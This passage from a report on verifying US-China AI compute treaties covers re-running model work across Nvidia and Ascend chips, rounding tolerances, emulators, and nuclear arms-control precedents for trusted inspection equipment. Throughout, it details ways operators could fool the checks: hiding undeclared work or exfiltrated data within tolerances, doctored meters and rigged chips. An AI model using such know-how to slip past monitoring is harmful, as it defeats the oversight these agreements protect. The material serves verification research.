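Karvonen and colleagues developed a way to judge closeness for inference. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The program then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the operator discloses the seed that generated the random numbers, inspectors can add the same ones and calculate:

gap = total for the inspectors' choice − total for the declared token

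The gap is zero when the tokens match. It is small if rounding changed the outcome of a close choice, and usually larger if the operator ran a different model. More than 98% of tokens matched in the experiments, and where they didn't, there were typically only two or three alternatives. By averaging the gaps over 300 tokens, the method could detect almost without error when an operator had compressed the parameters to 4 bits each to save money.

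The method became less sensitive when honest operators used a mixture of A100s and H200s. For one of the two models tested this way, it could not reliably detect a slight change in the setting that controls how random the output is. If two kinds of Nvidia chip differ enough to cause this, inspectors may need a wider tolerance for an Ascend chip.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* treats the tolerance inspectors allow as a communication channel, because an operator can hide information in it. The better a permitted computation predicts each token, the less room the operator has to send out the results of undeclared work. If an operator could freely choose between two tokens at 2% of positions, it could hide one bit in every 50 tokens, or 2.5 gigabytes in a trillion tokens. That is more than enough for research results, although sending out all the parameters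 of DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits each would take about 270 trillion tokens.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate tolerance for each operation in a model, such as one matrix multiplication. If the results differ by more than the tolerance, the two sides divide the computation into parts, find the first part on which they disagree, and divide that part again until a single operation remains. Checking that operation takes little compute, even if the model is large.

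Yao and colleagues compare two ways of setting the tolerance. One uses mathematics. If u is the largest relative error from rounding once, the error in a sum of n numbers is at most about:

(n − 1) × u × (the sum of the numbers' sizes)

This limit always holds because it allows for the worst case, in which every rounding error is in the same direction. If the errors are largely independent, a limit of about 4 × u × √n times the sum of the sizes is almost certain to hold. For 4,096 numbers, the second limit is 16 times tighter.

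The other way is to measure the differences. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on four kinds of Nvidia GPU, recorded the largest differences between any two GPUs for each operation, and multiplied these by three as a safety margin. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the mathematical limits.

Yao and colleagues then tried to change a model's answer by altering intermediate results as far as the tolerance allowed. Under the limit that always holds, they succeeded in up to 59% of attempts on BERT-large, an older language model. Under the limit for independent errors, they never succeeded on BERT-large but did in up to 2.4% of attempts on a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Under the measured limits, they never succeeded on any model, and 1,000 honest runs caused no false alarms.

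Measured limits cover only the differences that somebody has already measured, although they would be the obvious choice for a treaty. Adding an Ascend chip to the set could widen the limits for everyone. The experiments also used 32-bit numbers, while large models usually use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which have much larger rounding errors.

Tolerance has a more serious weakness if the operator does extra work without changing the declared answer. An operator might declare a batch of eight requests and actually process 16, using the other eight for something forbidden. Cankaya tested whether inspectors could notice such false claims by re-running A100 work on an H100:

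| False claim about the original computation | Resulting difference, compared with the normal difference between the chips | Can inspectors detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the stored parameters | 21–27 times | Yes |
| Attention kernel | 5–10 times | Yes |
| Batch size | About the same | No |
| How the operator split the model across chips | About the same | No |

### Reproducing every rounding error

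Inspectors can close these gaps by matching the original result exactly. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, by Megha Srivastava and colleagues (2024), was an early attempt to do this. In its method, the developer calculates with more digits than it needs and rounds after each operation. Two chips then give different results only for numbers close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. The developer records which way it rounded those numbers, and the inspector rounds them the same way.

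Calculating with extra digits and recording the rounding decisions produced identical training results on three types of Nvidia GPU, but the largest model had only 117 million parameters. The extra digits make the calculation slow, and Badash and colleagues point out that the record takes a lot of storage. Most later work has tried to predict the rounding instead, so that the developer doesn't have to change how it computes.

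Badash and colleagues worked out the arithmetic rules of Nvidia's tensor cores by giving them carefully chosen numbers. To learn how many digits the circuit keeps, they had it add products equal to 1 and −1 and a third, very small product, which they shrank until it vanished from the answer. Other tests revealed the order of addition and the direction of rounding. Using these rules, an ordinary processor reproduced the results of 100,000 small matrix multiplications bit for bit. The method worked for three generations of Nvidia chips and for both 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, but it covers only matrix multiplication.

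Cankaya extended the approach to the rest of a language model with an emulator that also runs entirely on ordinary processors. It adds numbers in the same order as each kernel and copies the lookup tables that Nvidia chips use for functions such as exponentials. To copy one of these tables, Cankaya tried all 4.3 billion possible 32-bit inputs and stored the outputs.

The emulator matched the output of the main building block of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, bit for bit on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. It matched the complete model's output only on an A100, with texts of up to 250 tokens. On the H100, very short texts sometimes triggered a proprietary Nvidia kernel that the emulator doesn't cover, and 38% of the numbers in one step were then wrong.

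Slow emulation is practical if inspectors re-run only a sample of the work. Cankaya calculates that repeating 3,200 exchanges with a large model, averaging 6,000 tokens each, takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Three modern server processors could do that much arithmetic in a day. Emulation needs at least ten times as much, so inspectors would need 30 or more processors to finish in the same time. If 0.1% of all exchanges were false, a sample of this size would give inspectors a 96% chance of catching at least one.

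An exact match can also confirm the declared batch size, because a different batch size usually changes the rounding. But Cankaya found that when the A100 processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size no longer affected the result, so extra requests would not have changed the numbers.

### What has worked for training

Nearly all these results concern inference. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, who propose cryptographic proofs of training, write that "no technical verification primitive for training exists". At *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), held in May, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed re-running as a way to check inference but left assurance of training for future research.

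Training is harder to repeat because the program also works backwards through the model and adds up corrections from many chips. Some common kernels for these steps add numbers in an unpredictable order. Developers can use predictable kernels instead, and Cankaya notes that leading developers already prefer them because repeatable runs are easier to debug. But Cankaya's emulator doesn't cover the backward steps.

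Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that inspectors can use different hardware to check training. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, they trained existing models further on GPUs and repeated parts of the work on ordinary processors. They divided each run into blocks that each covered a few of the model's layers for a few training steps, so an inspector could check one block without loading the whole model.

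For a model with 14 billion parameters, recording the boundaries of the blocks added 11–28% to the training time, depending on block size. The records took up at least 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. At that rate, the records for a billion examples would fill 87 petabytes, so a developer would have to discard most of them and recreate them when inspectors asked.

The ordinary processors didn't reproduce the GPUs' results exactly, but with 16-bit numbers, the rounding errors were far smaller than the changes needed to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. For inference, though, 16-bit rounding errors were large enough to conceal some changes to a model's answers, so Jin and colleagues recommend using 32-bit numbers for it. Requiring 32-bit numbers would make inference much slower on many accelerators.

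Sampling is also much better at exposing a large undeclared training run than a small act of sabotage. In a calculation for a model with eight billion parameters, checking 5% of the blocks gave a 99% chance of catching a developer that had skipped half the training steps. If the developer had instead tampered with a fifth of the parameters at a single step, checking 30% of the blocks gave only a 51% chance.

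Dividing a run into blocks could also make exact emulation practical for training. DeepSeek-V3 processed up to 63 million tokens at each step, which took about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If emulation needs ten times the usual arithmetic, a single server processor would take about 100 days to repeat one step. If each block were one of the model's 61 layers at one step, the processor could check a block in less than two days, and 300 processors could check 300 blocks in the same time. Someone would first have to build an emulator for the backward pass.

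### From Nvidia to Ascend

American inspectors could probably already reproduce the work of many Chinese data centres. The H800s and H20s that Nvidia sold to China belong to the same generation as the H100 and H200, whose results agreed exactly in Cankaya's tests. But there appears to be no published case of anyone reproducing results from Huawei's Ascend chips bit for bit on an Nvidia chip or an ordinary processor, or Nvidia's results on an Ascend chip.

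Published descriptions of Ascend chips show some of what an emulator would have to copy. According to *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026), the matrix unit keeps its running totals in a small buffer. If the totals don't fit, the chip moves them to its main memory and continues adding there. An emulator would have to make this move at the same point, because it could change how the numbers are grouped and rounded. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) reports that the matrix units of the older Ascend 910A handle only 16-bit numbers, so programmers have to approximate one 32-bit multiplication with three 16-bit ones. A rule requiring 32-bit numbers would therefore not make this chip's results match an H100's.

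The software running on the chips also differs. Cankaya used vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, in many of the tests. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) explains that the version for Ascend chips replaces large parts of vLLM and has its own attention kernels. Both sides could therefore run the same version number and still add numbers in a different order.

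An Ascend emulator may still be possible. Researchers have already used similar tests to work out the arithmetic of AMD's matrix circuits, and Badash and colleagues expect their tests to extend to other companies' chips. Huawei's msProbe tool compares individual operations on an Ascend chip with the same operations on a GPU, to help developers find errors when they move a model from one to the other. Inspectors could use the same kind of comparison to set tolerances for each operation.

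Running a model in 8-bit whole numbers would avoid part of the problem. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding unless the total becomes too large to store, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. An Ascend 910C and an H100 should therefore get identical results for each matrix multiplication. The steps between multiplications, such as exponentials, would still involve rounding.

According to Cankaya, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has kernels that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. DeepSeek described them in its April 2026 report on its V4 model and reported very little loss of speed, whereas an earlier American version slowed a model by about 20%. With these kernels, inspectors can repeat a computation without knowing the batch size, but they can't tell from the results whether the operator added undeclared requests to the batch. Cankaya suggests that an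 agreement could require kernels whose results do depend on the batch size, so that inspectors could detect a false declaration. Even a kernel with a fixed order of addition can give different results on Nvidia and Ascend chips, because their circuits round differently.

### Emulation, tolerance or the other side's chips

An inspecting state without hardware in common has three main ways to repeat the other side's work:

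| Method | Main cost | Main loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Emulate the other side's chip | Working out the chip's arithmetic and the order of addition in every kernel | Extra work that doesn't affect the declared result |
| Re-run on one's own chips and accept a tolerance | Measuring the normal differences between the two chips | Extra batches and hidden messages within the tolerance |
| Re-run on the other side's chips | Obtaining enough of the right chips | Chips that repeat the same falsehood |

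Emulation is the most convincing method when it works, because the inspecting state can use processors it trusts. But the two sides would have to update the emulator for each new chip and kernel library. An operator could also keep choosing kernels that the emulator doesn't yet cover. Inspectors could limit this by agreeing on a list of permitted kernels and treating results from any other kernel as unverified.

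The tolerance method, which accepts small differences between the two results, could be ready soonest because it requires only measurements on both kinds of chip. It would show if an operator had used a completely different model, skipped much of a declared training run or invented its results, but it would not reveal small amounts of extra work.

Using the other side's chips avoids most of the rounding problem, but inspectors would be relying on a chip that the other side made. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for a verification system, proposes giving the chip the inputs but not the declared answer, so that a rigged chip can't simply copy it. The chip could still be rigged in other ways. Suppose Huawei built its Ascend chips to skip the real work whenever the data contained a certain pattern, and to produce plausible numbers from a formula instead. A second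 Ascend chip would use the same formula and confirm the false result.

Inspectors could guard against this by also re-running some of the same segments on their own chips. The operator would then have to pass two tests. An exact match on an Ascend chip would rule out small deviations from what Ascend chips normally do, and a rough match on an Nvidia chip would rule out a formula that replaces the real computation.

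Export controls make this method easier for the United States than for China. American inspectors could buy Ascend chips, although they might need legal permission to use them. Chinese inspectors would need the newest Nvidia chips, which the United States doesn't allow China to buy, so they might have to run their checks on machines inside the United States.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving the same job to several untrusted suppliers, so that the customer gets the correct result as long as one of them is honest. The suppliers could use an American and a Chinese machine, but the two machines' results would have to match whenever both ran the job correctly. *Verde* achieves this with software that fixes the order of every addition. To follow one common order, an H100 and an Ascend chip would probably have to bypass their matrix circuits, which group additions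 differently. An H100's ordinary cores have about 7% of its tensor cores' 16-bit speed, and the operator would have to accept that slowdown on all its work, because inspectors choose what to check only after the work is done.

### Missile telemetry

American and Soviet arms controllers also had to interpret data from machines they hadn't built. During a test flight, a missile radioed telemetry to its designers, a stream of measurements such as acceleration and fuel use. The other side recorded it too, and its analysts could estimate the missile's throw-weight from the acceleration of each stage.

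In the 1970s the Soviet Union began encrypting some of its telemetry. SALT II prohibited encryption only if it impeded verification, and didn't list the measurements that verification required. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of encrypting nearly all the telemetry from its SS-25 missile. Soviet officials described the SS-25 as a permitted update of an older missile, the SS-13. Whether that was true depended partly on the SS-25's throw-weight. Soviet officials asked which signals the Americans needed, but American officials wouldn't tell them, because the answer would have revealed what American antennas could receive.

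START I replaced that vague rule with a requirement that each side broadcast its telemetry and hand over recordings of it. The treaty banned encryption, with few exceptions. Each side also had to provide the information needed to interpret the recordings, such as which numbers measured acceleration. The treaty arranged for each side to obtain equipment that could play the other's tapes.

A checkpoint is similarly hard to use without a description of the computation that produced it. For inference on Nvidia chips, Cankaya lists five things that an operator must disclose:

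- the exact type of chip
- the model's parameters, in the format the operator used
- how the operator split the model across chips
- the versions of all software, and any kernels the operator wrote itself
- the batch size each time the model ran

Only the batch size changes constantly, and the operator can record it as one number each time the model runs. If the server mixes requests at different stages in one batch, the operator also has to record each request's stage and length. For training, the record would have to include the order of the data and the order in which chips combined their corrections to the model.

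The agreement should name these items in advance and require them for all declared work. Under a rule like SALT II's, an operator could withhold batch sizes and argue that inspectors didn't need them. Inspectors would then have to explain what they were looking for, which could help a cheating operator hide it.

Kernels would be the hardest item to negotiate. A developer's own kernels can give it a large speed advantage, and American companies would be reluctant to show them to Chinese inspectors. Inspectors need only the compiled program to re-run work on the same type of chip, and they could use it inside a facility that both sides had secured. If they emulate the chip instead, they need to know the order in which the kernel adds numbers. The developer could disclose that order without sharing the source code, and inspectors could test the description by checking whether it predicts the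 kernel's results exactly.

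## Building inspection equipment that both sides trust

Power meters, network taps and machines for re-running computations would operate inside the inspected state's data centres, close to its secrets, and produce evidence for the other side. Each side would have reason to distrust equipment supplied by the other. An American-made tap in a Chinese data centre might copy a model's parameters for American intelligence, while a Chinese-made tap might send inspectors false data.

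Nuclear arms controllers divide the problem of trusting inspection equipment into authentication and certification. In authentication, the inspecting state satisfies itself that a device gives accurate results. In certification, the inspected state satisfies itself that the device reveals nothing it shouldn't. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) explains that either is fairly easy alone, but that both sides usually want to be the last to examine the equipment in private. Whoever handles a device last could add a transmitter or a hidden switch. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) points out that performance tests don't detect a hidden switch, because the device works correctly during tests and gives false results in real use.

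Russian inspectors who visited the United States in the early 2000s could not examine classified weapon components, so their hosts showed them a green light on an American radiation detector. One of the Russians remarked that the test proved only that the Americans had connected a green LED to a battery, according to Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019).

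### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a way for the agency to monitor plutonium from weapons programmes, including plutonium still in secret shapes. Shea, who headed the agency's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the experts first looked for an instrument that physically could not pick up secrets. They found none, so they chose to put ordinary radiation detectors behind an information barrier, equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only a permitted answer.

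The instrument would answer three questions about a sealed container:

- Does it contain plutonium?
- Is there less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, as in weapons?
- Is the mass of plutonium above an agreed minimum?

The exact composition and mass could help someone work out a warhead's design, but a yes or no answer to each question would not. The experts also considered checking that each item was a warhead of a declared model, but decided against it because it would have raised much greater security concerns. As a result, a container could pass even if it had never held part of a warhead.

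American, Russian and IAEA specialists specified the instrument together. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes a shielded cabinet with no hard drives and with its programs in read-only memory. Secret data stayed in memory that was erased when the power went off, and a separate circuit cut the power if anyone opened the cabinet.

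The instrument had two modes to help inspectors confirm that it worked as claimed. In open mode, they could measure plutonium that wasn't secret and see all the data. In secure mode, they saw only the final results. The measuring computer received no signal indicating which mode was on, so it was harder to rig it to give false results only in secure mode. A doctored program might still have identified a test sample by its radiation.

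Two American prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see the diagnostic data, and engineers spent a long time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested a display that would show error codes only to the inspected state, with a barrier to stop that state from tampering with the measurement through the display.

A Russian laboratory in Sarov completed its version in 2009, seven years after the initiative ended. When it demonstrated the instrument that June, the American observers had to stay in a conference room elsewhere on the site. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, describes how the observers checked that the video they saw each afternoon was genuine. They telephoned the operators and asked them to wave at the camera, and gave them unpredictable objects to show on film, such as an airline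 baggage tag. They also chose which plutonium sample the instrument would measure next. The results matched the samples' certified values, which was good evidence that the instrument worked on known samples but weaker evidence about what it would do with a secret one.

### A detector designed by Britain and Norway

In 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began designing an information barrier together. Each country built a prototype from the same design. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe a battery-powered unit made from standard commercial parts, with a radiation detector and a red and a green light. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to swap any module for a spare, and could take the original away to examine. After a measurement, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data.

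Both prototypes worked in a 2009 exercise in which Norway played the nuclear-armed state and radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. A later version compared the two types of plutonium, and the team tested it on real samples at Dounreay, Scotland, in 2012. The team also wrote the software in both a high-level programming language and low-level instructions close to the processor's own, to find out which version was easier to check.

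The exercises showed that a device's surroundings can also undermine trust in its readings. In 2010 the British hosts withheld the plans of a building and details of how the container was built, so the Norwegian inspectors could not rule out that something in either one would cause a false reading. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) calls the instrument a research tool and warns that using it in a real inspection would be challenging. Even an accurate power meter could mislead AI inspectors if the operator had run a second cable around it.

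### A processor with 4,237 transistors

Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern chip, and enthusiasts have photographed it and published its complete circuit. Because the processor was designed in the 1970s, its engineers are very unlikely to have planted a weakness that would defeat an instrument nobody had yet imagined.

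The instrument compares an object with a template, which is a recording of the radiation from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. It counts gamma rays in 12 energy bands and calculates:

χ² = the sum over all bands of (M − T)² ÷ T

Here M is the number of gamma rays measured in a band and T is the number in the template. If the total is small enough, the object passes. The processor runs at only one megahertz, but a measurement takes only two to three minutes. The results were essentially as good as those of a modern detector system.

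Kütt and Glaser tested the instrument on small laboratory sources, not on weapons material. The instrument also relies on a commercial power supply and a converter chip that inspectors would have to check separately. The template is secret, and somebody has to store it between inspections.

### A measurement that cancels itself out

In 2014, Glaser, together with the computer scientist Boaz Barak and the physicist Robert Goldston, proposed a way to avoid storing a readable template. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

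An inspector would send neutrons through a warhead and count those that reached each of many detectors behind it. The counts would form a kind of X-ray image, which is secret. So before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with enough counts to bring the expected total to the same number, N:

preloaded count = N − count expected from a genuine warhead

Suppose N is 5,000 and a genuine warhead would add 1,200 counts at one detector. The host preloads it with 3,800. If the warhead is genuine, this detector and all the others finish at about 5,000, and the inspector sees a blank image with random variation of about 71 counts, the square root of 5,000. If someone has replaced a heavy part with a lighter one and 1,500 neutrons get through, the detector finishes at 5,300, too far from 5,000 to be chance.

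A dishonest host could preload the detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets, and the inspector chooses which to use on the object being tested and which on a warhead already accepted as genuine. A host that has doctored one set has a 50% chance of being caught in each round, and a 97% chance over five rounds. The detectors can be tubes of gel in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so the test needs no electronics that either side could rig.

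In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston showed that the method could distinguish arrangements of small metal cubes. No one has published a test on a real warhead. Peter Marleau, a physicist who works on a related design, told R&D World that the preloaded template and the detector would be off limits to inspectors, and that results are hard to trust when inspectors control so little of the measurement. Assigning the detectors at random answers part of this objection, but inspectors still need one warhead they know is genuine.

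### Why none became routine

The Trilateral Initiative ended for political reasons. By late 2001 the United States and Russia were close to settling a model agreement, but the Bush administration withdrew American support for a disarmament agenda that included the initiative, and the Putin government was less interested than its predecessor. In 2002 the parties declared the work a success and left it to each state to sign its own agreement with the IAEA, but neither did. There has been little demand for such equipment since, because no treaty has required inspectors to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead.

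The initiative's working group reported in 2002 that it had found no technical problem that would prevent inspections, but Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that thirty years of research had not produced a system that satisfied both sides at once. The later conclusion deserves more weight because the working group reported before the Russian instrument was complete.

Simpler radiation detectors did become routine. Under New START, inspectors could use neutron detectors to confirm that an object declared to be non-nuclear was not a warhead. If the declaration was true, the reading revealed nothing secret, so the detector needed no information barrier. An AI agreement could similarly begin with measurements that its parties don't mind sharing, such as a building's total electricity use.

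### Choosing one unit in twenty

Random selection lets both sides examine the equipment without either being the last to examine it alone. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron propose that the two sides design a device together and the host then certify several identical copies. The inspectors choose one copy for use and at least one other to take home and dismantle. Before using the first copy, the two sides test it together. They also seal the remaining copies as spares.

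Suppose the inspected state delivers 20 power meters and has doctored one of them. The inspectors have a 1 in 20 chance of installing the doctored meter. If they also dismantle five others, they have a 1 in 4 chance of finding it. Doctoring more meters makes it likelier that one is installed, but also that the inspectors find one:

| Doctored meters out of 20 | Chance that one is installed and the five dismantled are all clean | Chance that the inspectors find a doctored meter |
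|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% |
| 3 | 8% | 60% |
| 5 | 6% | 81% |
| 10 | 1% | 98% |
| 20 | 0% | 100% |

The cheat's best chance of success is therefore 8%, with a 60% risk of exposure. The odds are worse for a cheat who needs many doctored devices. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes about 161 Nvidia racks. If a data centre had 1,000 racks with one tap on each, the supplier would have to doctor about 16% of the taps and then move the forbidden work to the racks that received them. Inspectors who dismantled 20 taps would have a 97% chance of finding a doctored one.

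These figures hold only if the inspectors would recognise a doctored device. If all 20 meters had the same flaw and it looked like a normal part of the agreed design, dismantling every one might not reveal it. Random selection also can't detect changes made after the devices are chosen. In *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn that the method only moves the checking to a better time and place, and that inspectors must be sure nobody alters either the installed copy or the dismantled one. This is hardest for the installed copy, which may be deep inside the host's territory. Seals and cameras help, but inspectors must also be able to trust that equipment.

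The dismantling also has to happen before a device handles secrets, because the inspected state won't let it leave afterward. Tolk recommends buying parts anonymously where possible, so that an adversary doesn't know which ones to alter. He also recommends buying enough critical chips at the start to last the whole agreement, preferably from a single production batch. For an AI agreement, that would mean storing years of spare parts under the seals of both states.

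### Meters and taps that inspectors can understand

A power meter could run on a processor as simple as the 6502. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, two readings a second were enough to detect training. A one-megahertz processor has half a million clock cycles between readings at that rate, which is ample for adding up energy but not enough for the most demanding analysis.

A network tap has to process far more data. A 6502 processor takes roughly ten microseconds to copy one byte, so it can copy about 100,000 bytes a second. The chips in Nvidia's 72-chip rack can exchange 65 trillion bytes a second. Even a tap that kept only one message in a million would need about 650 of these processors just to copy the data.

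Chips from around 2010 may be a reasonable compromise between speed and ease of inspection. Puschner and colleagues' microscope comparison found every planted difference in chips with features of 40 nanometres or more. Network chips of that generation could switch hundreds of gigabits a second, close to the speed of one modern link between servers, although they would need newer parts to receive the signal. Taps on the links between racks could therefore use chips that laboratories can check fairly well, but taps inside a rack probably could not.

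The two states could agree on a public design and each build its own version, as Britain and Norway did. The best way to connect the two versions is different for authentication and certification. For authentication, the devices should work side by side. A splitter in an optical fibre could send the same light to an American recorder and a Chinese one, and inspectors would investigate if the recordings differed. For certification, the devices should be in series, so that anything the American recorder sends out must pass through a Chinese filter that blocks all but the permitted answer. The American recorder could sign each message so that the American side can check that the filter has not changed the answer, but the signature should follow fixed rules that leave no room for hidden information.

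Rivals may find it harder to agree on the equipment's enclosure than on its electronics. Aarne and Petrie expect that experts could check existing software and chip designs, but physical protection against tampering is a less developed science with few formal methods of proof. They therefore suggest that rivals design the enclosure together from the start.

### Which chips to put in a trusted cluster

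Inspectors would re-run declared work on a trusted cluster. It would probably be located in the inspected country, so that models and training data never left that country, and be protected by guards and seals from both countries. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the main tasks that remain before inspectors can use taps and sensors to verify an agreement.

The cluster needs processors, and the United States and China may have none that both trust. One answer is to use hardware old or simple enough to inspect. How slow that would be depends on the machine. A useful unit of work is one layer of DeepSeek-V3 at one training step, which takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP:

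| Machine | Approximate useful speed | Time to repeat one block |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 10 minutes |
| Modern server processor emulating an accelerator | 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s | Just under 2 days |
| Nvidia M2090, a 40-nanometre chip from 2011 | 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s | 5 days |
| 6502 | 1,000 FLOP/s | 7 million years |

The M2090 is about 750 times slower than an H100, but 15 of them could still repeat 300 blocks in 100 days, and a sample of that size would probably expose false records covering 1% of the work. So inspectors can use a slow cluster if the developer divides its training run into small enough blocks and keeps the records. If they had to repeat longer segments, finishing in 100 days would take 87 H100s or about 65,000 M2090s, and the M2090s would draw some 15 megawatts.

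Old accelerators have other drawbacks. An M2090 has about three billion transistors, far too many for anyone to check by hand. It also rounds differently from both an H100 and an Ascend chip, so inspectors would have to accept approximate matches.

Ordinary server processors are probably the better choice for the inspection cluster, with half from each country. China's Loongson makes processors with its own instruction set, and Intel and AMD make American ones. They all follow a common standard for basic arithmetic, so their answers should match to the last bit if they run the same emulator and it fixes the order of every operation. A processor rigged to approve false records would then disagree with its counterpart from the other country. Neither side would have to trust the other's processors, though both would have to trust the emulator, whose code they could read. Until someone builds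 such emulators for training and for Ascend chips, the cluster would need accelerators from both countries, and inspectors would have to allow for differences in their results.

The room itself has to protect the inspected state's secrets, with shielding, no outside connection and no way to remove a disk. Comparing the processors' answers doesn't protect them, because the rival's processors would read the secrets during the check. Even the answers could leak information. If the cluster gave a separate yes or no for each of 300 blocks, a rigged processor could use false alarms to spell out a 256-bit encryption key, so the cluster should give one answer for the whole batch. The time the check takes can also reveal information. Tolk gives the example of a radiation detector that finishes early because its source is strong. The cluster should therefore release its answer at a fixed time, however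 long the check took.

When the agreement ended, the two sides would have to destroy the storage and perhaps the processors. Ordinary processors have another advantage, because the United States might object to sending its newest accelerators to China, even under guard.

### Research between rivals

Scientists can begin this work before their governments agree on a treaty. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near both countries' nuclear test sites. By July, two years before the Joint Verification Experiment, the Soviet Union had let American seismologists start running their own instruments at Karkaralinsk, in a closed region about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

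Both governments restricted the arrangement. When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in February 1987, it made the Americans switch off the instruments during explosions. The US government would let Soviet scientists visit the Nevada sites only if they also attended a demonstration of its preferred way of measuring explosions, which they at first declined to do. The stations could not verify a treaty under these conditions, but they gave seismologists data on how the local rock carried seismic waves and showed both governments what such equipment involved.

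Russian and American nuclear weapons laboratories have also worked together on trusted electronics. In *Trusted Processor*, Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues (2007) presented a processor for information barriers on behalf of a Russian laboratory and Sandia in the United States.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks of similar work on AI. Joint research could speed up the development of dangerous capabilities everywhere or help a rival catch up. It could also expose sensitive information, or let one side plant a backdoor in shared infrastructure. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification methods are among the areas best suited to cooperation. This is a conclusion about relative safety, since they compare the risks of different fields without trying to measure the benefits.

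Some verification projects are safer to share than others. A joint project on power meters or sealed enclosures would teach neither side much about building AI. But an emulator for Ascend chips would require detailed knowledge of Huawei's kernels, and measuring how efficiently each side's chips run could show a rival where to improve. Bucknall and colleagues cite a case from the early 1960s, when the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain to the Soviet Union without revealing weapon secrets.

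The Open Skies Treaty, also cited by Bucknall and colleagues, offers a model for testing shared equipment. A country about to be photographed from the air could inspect the other side's aircraft and sensors before the flight, or supply its own aircraft. American and Chinese laboratories could similarly exchange prototype meters and taps, and each could try to make the other's device give false readings or leak information. But a government laboratory that found a flaw might keep it secret for later use. Publishing the designs and paying outside researchers for every flaw they report would reduce the benefit of keeping it secret, because someone else might find the same flaw first.

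## Combining the checks and settling disputes

No single check could enforce a training limit, so inspectors would use several at once. Suppose the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. American data centres use Nvidia chips, while Chinese ones use mostly Ascend 910Cs and some older Nvidia chips. Each country admits the other's inspectors to its declared sites. Some checks could begin within weeks, and others would take years to build.

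### The first months

The ban in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would apply from the first day, but each state would have 120 days to submit its register of chips. About 29,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, so a state could finish a forbidden run before its register was due. The draft's commentary suggests a faster schedule, in which owners declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30. A run on 29,000 chips would be 40% complete when inspectors learned of the site. But a site with just under 100,000 chips could finish the run in a month, before its declaration was due, so inspectors would need to be at the largest sites before the ban began.

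| When | What inspectors could use | What differs at Ascend sites |
|---|---|---|
| Within weeks | Satellite images, witnesses, chip counts, cameras, seals, electricity meters at the site entrance | Very little |
| After months of calibration | Energy accounting, recognising training from its power pattern, re-running work with a tolerance | Researchers would start with almost no published measurements |
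| After new equipment | Taps inside racks, a trusted cluster, emulators for training, jointly secured chips | Taps and emulators need separate designs |

Inspectors could start re-running declared inference on Nvidia chips early, including those in China. The last row of the table would take longest. Harack, Trager and colleagues estimated in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025) that rules on data-centre computing could become verifiable within a few years of serious effort. Their scheme needs special-purpose verification hardware in each data centre, and a separate data centre as a trusted cluster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that on-chip security features able to resist a state's covert attacks would take two to five years.

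Early measurements could be rough because the limit is high. At a site with 100,000 Ascend 910Cs, a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy between 36,000 and 48,000 chips, depending on how efficiently they ran. Inspectors' estimate of the site's computing could therefore be off by a third of its capacity, and they would still notice the run. But if the developer spread the run evenly over ten such sites, an error of 4% at each could hide it.

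### Chips that nobody can check yet

Scher and colleagues propose a fallback for chips whose use inspectors can't verify. If the treaty's technical body decides that the available methods don't give enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep checking that they're off. Inspectors don't need to know a chip's design to do this, because a chip that draws no power can't compute.

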